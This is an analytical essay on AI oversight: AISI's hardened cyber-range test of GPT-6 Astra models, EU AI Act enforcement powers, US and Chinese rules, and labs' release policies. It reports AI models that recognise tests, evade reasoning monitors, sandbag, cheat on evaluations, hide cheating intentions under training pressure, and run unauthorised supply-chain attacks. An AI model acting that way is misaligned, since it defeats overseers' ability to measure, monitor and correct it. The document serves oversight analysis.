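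The Office also needs people and equipment to exercise this right. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his tasks include model testing. Safe laboratories are harder to arrange. Even AISI, which has years of experience, found that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security.

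### The test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, in which the designers had deliberately left a way in. Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find one that the network's designers had missed.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections have separate systems for controlling accounts. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual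 machines.

Each model started without login details on a computer connected to the network. It had to take control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. The testers gave it no guidance beyond that goal.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
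| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Headlines about GPT-6.2 Astra cited its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra won all twelve times, which is strong evidence of a high success rate even from so few runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win twelve times in a row in only about one in twenty such experiments.

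The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had also not seen this approach in its earlier simulations.

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security staff were watching, and AISI had disabled a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI therefore treats the test as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold.

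Other conditions made the test harder, as the models had no internet access and the network was small, with no cloud services, old software or careless users to exploit. A bigger budget or human guidance might also have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the models' general hacking ability better than their chances against a well-staffed company, where an alert defender might have removed them from the network within the first hour.

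AISI did well as a detector. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the release on 17 November. AISI measured a dangerous ability with its own methods and published the limits of its test along with the results. It also concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

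AISI's result agreed with OpenAI's own judgement, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if they disagreed. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards than those on the version AISI tested, but no public evidence establishes that AISI's result was the reason, and AISI could not have ordered OpenAI to tighten them.

### When a model recognises the test

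Unlike a food sample, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Hiding the test setting from an agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to conceal its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

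A hypothetical example shows why this matters for alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of those it takes for real work. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, the tester will measure

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

If its successor recognises 90 per cent but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.9 per cent. A regulator comparing the two system cards would see reported misbehaviour fall by more than half, although both models would misbehave 10 per cent of the time in real work.

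A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects without AISI's authorisation. An alignment test can evidently still catch a great deal of bad behaviour. But if a model acts badly because it has worked out that nothing is real, the test will overstate the danger. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate of how often the model would do this in use.

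Capability scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. A model could also cheat, for example by finding the answer in a stray file instead of breaking into the network, and get the same score as one that had broken in. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

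Testers can look for both errors in the records of what the model did, but these records are very long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even if most of that was the same text processed repeatedly, nobody could read twelve such runs closely in a few days. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators decide which parts to examine.

Developers and testers also rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever this reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so anyone who counted only its written plans would have wrongly concluded that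 it was cheating less.

An authority therefore cannot interpret a model's reasoning without knowing how the developer trained it. OpenAI ran its experiment deliberately and published the result, but an outside tester with a few days' access to a finished model would be unlikely to discover that its developer had applied such a penalty. Authorities with a right to test models therefore also need a right to ask about training. The AI Office can already request this information from providers, while AISI has to rely on the developer's cooperation.

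### Is testing the weakest link?

The case against testing is that developers can refuse access, evaluators get too little time, and models may behave differently in use than in tests. It applies mainly to the most advanced models, because outsiders can test older models for as long as they need, and the newest models are the most likely to detect that they are being tested.

Access is voluntary in Britain and the United States, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to refuse access. The EU's legal power to demand it works well for models on the European market, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The power works poorly before release and for internal models, which may fall outside the Act. The AI Office also can't use it well without knowing which model to ask about.

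Evaluators need no permission to test models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But outsiders can usually test these models only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies.

AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for only six median-length runs one after another. To complete twelve, it had to run several at once, so it could learn less from each before starting the next. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, and the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had described the same problem with other cyber benchmarks.

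Staged release is the best response because it lets testing continue while few people have access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after safety tests revealed critical hacking abilities. OpenAI gave only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. But the developer decides how long each stage lasts and may shorten it if a competitor launches a model.

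Short tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. SecureBio found a missing safeguard in four days, and AISI took four days to show that a model could break into a hardened network. Both findings were credible without further testing. Showing that a model is safe takes much longer, because the tester has to rule out that better prompts, larger budgets or newer versions would reveal a danger. Authorities should therefore act on a short test that finds danger but give little weight to one that finds none.

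Differences between testing and use are harder to address. Developers can monitor models after release, and OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning. This should catch some conduct that a model hides from testers. It works less well if training has taught the model to hide its intentions, or if staff misjudge the warnings, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

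Monitoring is more reliable against human misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeds. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But ten attempts are much easier to notice than one, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

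The developer normally keeps the results of this monitoring to itself. An authority could check the tests by asking for the rate of misbehaviour both in testing and in use. If a developer measured 2 per cent in its tests and 10 per cent in use, the gap would show that the tests were misleading, provided that the developer counted misbehaviour the same way in both.

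## Changing behaviour: enforcement by public authorities

A test result has no effect until somebody acts on it. When SecureBio found a missing safeguard in a new OpenAI model, OpenAI corrected it within a week without being ordered to. Public authorities matter most when a developer is reluctant to make the correction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had, on paper, some of the strongest powers to require corrections.

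### The EU's powers, from mildest to most severe

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Office held such discussions for a year before it had any power to compel compliance.

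| Power | What the Commission must do or show first | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consult the AI Board; find the earlier answers insufficient, or be investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raises serious concern | Compliance or stronger safeguards |
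| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Show that the step is necessary and appropriate | Removal from the EU market |
| Fine (Article 101) | Find intent or negligence, send preliminary findings and hear the provider | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Information requests are the easiest power to use. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. A provider that ignores the request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine.

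An evaluation takes more preparation because the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the Commission rights that evaluators who test by invitation lack. The Commission can request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did, so the provider can't learn from them what the testers are looking for.

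The European Commission's *Article 93*, on corrective measures, is oddly worded. It lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative, but that clause omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for the far more drastic step of taking a model off the market. A court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In practice, then, the AI Office can order little until it can test models well.

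Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that fails to comply. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of imposing its own terms. A recall ends only the model's availability in the EU, so the developer could keep using the model internally or selling it elsewhere, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

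The procedural regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order these measures, including blocking a release, before it opens proceedings. A provider would have some grounds to contest such an order, because the Commission adopted the regulation to implement the Act, not to extend it, and none of the four articles in the table mentions interim measures.

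The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30 per cent of a year's turnover. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request about that conduct restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

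The break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before fines became possible on 2 August. OpenAI's duties already applied, but the company could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct that predates the penalty. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody had corrected.

### The record up to December 2026

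The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, considers misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request without penalty, but the AI Act makes no such exception.

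| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal information requests |
| 1 September | Commission confirms that over 30 companies have received them |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 14 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| By 24 November | Commission describes further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are in preparation |

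Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the September announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes her as ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations. In October she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin adds that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

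The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that helps to improve itself. The panel can issue a formal alert about a model, which would be grounds for evaluating it. No such alert is publicly known.

The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter may be describing a second round of questions or giving a fuller account of the October requests.

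According to the Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed sources, formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, no model evaluation, corrective order, restriction or fine under these powers is publicly known.

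The Commission has not evaluated a model, although it could have done so without opening formal proceedings. Under the procedural regulation, it opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and it can use its other powers before that. To test a model because a company's answers were inadequate, it first had to ask for information formally, which it has now done. But it could have evaluated a model in August to investigate a systemic risk, without waiting for any answers.

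The authority may have held back because of the dispute over whether the Act covers research and testing. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. A cautious authority would not want to lose its first case on that point. The director's unclear drafting may therefore be one reason the effector is slow to act.

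### How many people enforce the rules

On 30 July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of them did not supervise model providers. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38, a total of 72. Other counts differ slightly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the total for the two teams at 71, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

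The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a useful comparison because it also oversees a small number of technically difficult facilities. In 2024 it had about 2,800 staff for 94 operating power reactors, or roughly 30 people per reactor. The AI Office's two teams had 72 people for the 30 or more companies that received requests, or about two per company. The commission also permanently stations at least two inspectors at each of about 54 power plants, so these inspectors alone outnumber the AI Office's two teams combined.

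The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office. The nuclear regulator also licenses reactors and oversees radioactive materials in hospitals and industry, and it has had half a century to grow. Perhaps a dozen companies make models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and the Office can concentrate on those. It can also hire outside experts and call on the 60 members of its scientific panel. But these experts cannot replace permanent staff who know one company's systems well enough to notice when its answers are incomplete.

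The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which would bring the two teams to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Recruitment may be a constraint as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office attracted strong researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute but left senior posts empty. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment only about twenty months later, around the start of enforcement.

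### National authorities

Member states will do most of the enforcement of the rules for high-risk systems. By 2 August 2025, each had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves independent assessors. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

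In a newer count, dated 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) rated the position as clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria was among the six because it had appointed neither authority, although it had opened an advice desk for companies. The two counts measure different things, so the change from eight to nine doesn't show that one more state complied between March and June. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no designated national supervisor and that Danes therefore had no domestic route for complaints.

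A clearly appointed authority may still lack the expertise it needs. An agency that has checked toys for decades may have nobody who can test a hiring program for bias, and there is no EU-wide figure for how many of the new authorities have such staff. Ireland is dividing the work among 15 bodies. Each will oversee an industry it knows, but Ireland will have to find technical staff for all 15 or share a few between them.

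The postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives the slower states time to catch up. It does not entirely excuse the gap, because national authorities already share responsibility for enforcing the Act's transparency rules and its bans on AI uses such as harmful manipulation. A state with no authority cannot impose the fines for prohibited uses, which can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, more than double the ceiling for model providers.

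### Penalties in California and New York

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. A large developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, makes a false statement or does not report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General brings the cases, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers.

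These are small sums for these companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Its maximum fine under the EU's 3 per cent rule would be $600 million. A court could multiply California's penalty if it counted many violations, but even a hundred violations would cost this developer only 0.5 per cent of its annual revenue. Neither law gives officials the power to stop a release or order a model's withdrawal.

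Even a small fine can hurt a company if the finding behind it damages the company's reputation or helps someone suing it. No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known, although there has been at least one detailed complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows that it may be hard to penalise a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote and can interpret.

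State officials have had more influence through charity law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Attorneys General of California and Delaware could have opposed the change because a charity controlled the company. In return for not objecting, they obtained safety commitments, including that a committee of the charity's board can halt the release of a model. This is a stronger remedy than anything in SB 53, but it applies to only one company, and the officials could obtain it only because OpenAI needed them not to object.

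### Federal sanctions without a safety standard

In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This was one of the harshest sanctions on an AI developer that year, and it had nothing to do with safety rules. The government typically reserves the label for foreign adversaries (foxxelabs, *AI Safety Coalition Forms as Ireland Prepares National AI Office*). It can exclude a company from defence work and give other contractors a reason to avoid its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with a supporting statement from over 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

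As an effector, the label was powerful and quick. But it enforced the customer's demand for fewer restrictions, and it penalised a developer for keeping a limit on how people could use its models. If other developers conclude that such limits are bad for business, the sanction will have made the risks worse. The label is therefore poor evidence that the United States can correct unsafe conduct, though it shows how much the government can do to a developer when it wants to.

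The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model because of its advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service reported. This was much closer to safety enforcement, and it took effect without any of the procedure that the EU requires. But no published rule sets out when the next developer should expect the same treatment, or prevents officials from sparing a company they favour.

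The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would give such action a legal basis.

| Proposal | Main addition to enforcement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Depends on how quickly officials can review models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against others | Most measures start 18 months after enactment |

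All three bills would create a regulator, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place, but none had become law by early December. The revised FRONTIER Act would strengthen the effector more than the director, since officials could block a model without a binding standard to judge it by. The MONITOR Act would change more, because the lack of an official objection would no longer be enough for a developer to release a model.

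### Permission before release in China

China already requires something close to a licence for many consumer AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Although the law calls this a filing, the regulator tests the service, and the provider can't properly launch until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024 it had accepted filings for 302 services.

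A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical pass marks for the tests. Assessors must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse. No AI law in Europe or the United States sets a figure this definite for a model's behaviour.

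China requires permission before launch, so a service waits until the regulator has time to examine it, whereas in the EU a model goes on sale even if the AI Office has had no time to examine it. Because the provider needs permission at the outset, the effector can have an effect without first having to discover a breach, prove negligence or defend its decision on appeal.

China has a strong effector, but the standard it enforces gives most attention to what a service says, starting with political content that the state forbids. A chatbot could pass by refusing the questions it is supposed to refuse and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

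A Western version would need many more reviewers. Suppose 15 companies each released four advanced models a year, and each review took six people four weeks. The 60 reviews would take 60 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 33 full-time reviewers, or nearly all of the AI Office's safety team, which would leave almost nobody to investigate incidents. With half as many reviewers, releases would queue for months, and companies would press politicians to approve models with less scrutiny.

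### Lawsuits and other laws

Private lawsuits can cost a developer far more than the state penalties. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books, 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. Lawsuits can also precede product changes. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after several families sued it over harm to their children. Public criticism and pressure from legislators probably contributed too.

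Courts are less suited to preventing a catastrophe. They need a plaintiff who has suffered harm, so a near miss may never reach them, and they usually award compensation only after the harm is done. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for $1 trillion in damage, which weakens its incentive to avoid the worst outcomes. Victims may struggle to prove which of the developer's decisions caused their loss. Some of these obstacles are smaller when an agent breaks into an identifiable company's network. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, and that case may be an early test.

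The EU can also use the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms and search engines. The maximum fine under that law is 6 per cent of turnover, twice the AI Act's ceiling for model providers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after its built-in chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. X had restricted the feature earlier that month, when regulators in several countries were threatening action and some had blocked Grok. The threat of enforcement seems to have worked faster than any formal decision could have, though its effect is hard to separate from that of public outrage.

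The Commission has since brought ChatGPT under the same law by designating it a very large search engine. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises work by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald on why this cannot replace the AI Act. The platform law suits risks from a service's design and use, such as risks to elections or minors, but it does not regulate how companies build and train models. It also does not cover a model that nobody outside the company uses, because such a model is not a platform.

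The quickest order has come under data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country almost at once. It restored the service about four weeks later with more information for users, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. A public authority can evidently change an AI company's conduct within days, provided it has a clear legal basis and is willing to act before arguing its case.

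### Is four months long enough to judge?

The claim that public enforcement is the weakest component of AI oversight rests first on how little enforcement there has been. After a year of serious incidents, the European Commission has sent letters, California has announced no penalty, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

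The obvious reply is that European enforcement is always slow.

| EU law | Enforceable from | First large fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
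| AI Act, model providers | August 2026 | None by 6 December 2026 | – |

Judged by the pace of the Digital Services Act, the absence of a fine after four months means almost nothing. The AI Office started reasonably quickly, sending its first requests after three weeks. But at that pace, a penalty for a model released in August 2026 would arrive in late 2028, when the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. For a danger that changes this quickly, evaluations and interim orders matter more than fines, and the Commission has not used those either.

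Defenders can also argue that a threat works without anyone seeing it used, as the theory of the enforcement pyramid predicts. There are some signs of this in that most leading providers signed the Code of Practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents privately in July, shortly before it gained the power to fine them. But the Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, and Meta has refused to sign the Code without any visible consequence. The best evidence would be a company changing its practices after a letter or meeting. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such changes, but their answers are confidential.

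A threat also has to be credible, and American pressure may weaken this one. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission might hesitate to start a similar dispute over AI, although fear of retaliation did not stop it from announcing the Google fine.

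The effector in Europe is therefore untested. It has few staff, and a question about internal research remains unresolved. It should become clear with time whether the Commission is willing to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

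In California, waiting will settle much less. Even if the Attorney General brought a case now and won, the penalty under SB 53 would be at most $1 million per violation. Only a very large number of violations would produce a total that mattered to a leading developer, and the law provides no way to take the model out of use.

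## Changing behaviour: companies' own safety policies

A company that delays a model starts losing money immediately. If a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion expects its next model to add 10 per cent, each week of delay costs it about $38 million, even if no customer leaves for a competitor. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to explain why such a company would wait. Yet promises to wait are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting both deployment and development. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends on who inside it can stop a release and on what the company would lose by going ahead.

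### Who can stop a release

| Company | Who decides | Who advises or objects | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group; any employee can raise concerns | Board |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and outside reviewers; staff can report breaches anonymously | Board |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal councils that review the case for a model's safety | Safety and responsibility staff | Google's leadership |

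OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in the most detail. Staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group reviews the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its recommendation. The chief executive can also decide without consulting the group, because it has no power under the framework to "filibuster".

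The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but may find that power difficult to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not about a particular release, so it is imperfect evidence, but a board that wanted to stop a profitable model would face the same employees and investors.

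Anthropic has tried to give its board more independence. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. In 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to show the board and the trust their evidence before proceeding with a model that needed stronger safeguards. Under the present policy, both bodies must also approve some risk reports. Google DeepMind's safety councils are made up of the company's own staff, so an objection has to succeed within the management structure.

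A company can also bypass its internal committee. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it.

### When a rival moves first

All three companies allow a competitor's conduct to affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements if it judges that the overall risk has not risen meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

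The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. If OpenAI's stopped only 70, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but would let through 30 times as many dangerous requests as before. Preventing this would depend on the first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. But once the rival's model is available, a determined criminal can use that instead, so the added risk from OpenAI's model may look small. Every company that follows the same reasoning can lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

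OpenAI must announce a change, so outsiders can at least see when it uses the clause, and no such announcement is publicly known. Anthropic's two promises to delay depend even more directly on rivals. Google DeepMind also allows itself to take rivals' risks into account, and it has warned that its safeguards fully protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

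OpenAI faced its own highest cyber threshold for the first time in August 2026. For a model at that level, called Critical, the company's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The published framework describes such controls only for the High level, one step down, so OpenAI still had to specify the Critical-level controls before it could end any halt.

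OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before the rating, in response to the Hugging Face breach in July. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause only for Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

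On 18 August some Astra training and testing was running under the new requirements. Many other tasks remained paused, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

| What the policy required | What OpenAI did | Do they match? |
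|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused work that fell short of new security rules; other work continued | Depends on when the duty began |
| Protect the model adequately during development | Added encryption, isolation, monitoring and an alignment test before internal use | Plausibly, but outsiders cannot check |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August | No |
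| Publish the reasons for release and the safeguards | Published a system card on the day of release | Yes |

If the duty to halt began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI already had its safeguards in place and had nothing to halt. If it began on 7 August, some development continued while the company was still defining its stronger requirements. The framework's wording slightly supports OpenAI, because it calls for additional safeguards and does not mention a halt for models that are only forecast to reach Critical. But OpenAI chose when to make the rating formal, and by then a halt was unnecessary. Most people who read the promise in 2025 would have expected something stricter.

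OpenAI promised to update its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress on 18 August, but the September rating still used the 2025 thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI therefore designed its Critical safeguards and judged them sufficient without first publishing a standard for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises an internal safeguards report that informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. Some of the details it omits would help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot check OpenAI's judgement.

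OpenAI deserves some credit for rating Astra Critical. Without expert guidance, the model took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version with its full protections. But the outside testers at Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI could have argued for rating the model only High. It chose the stricter rating, which brought extra cost and scrutiny. A Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, so the choice was partly in the company's interest.

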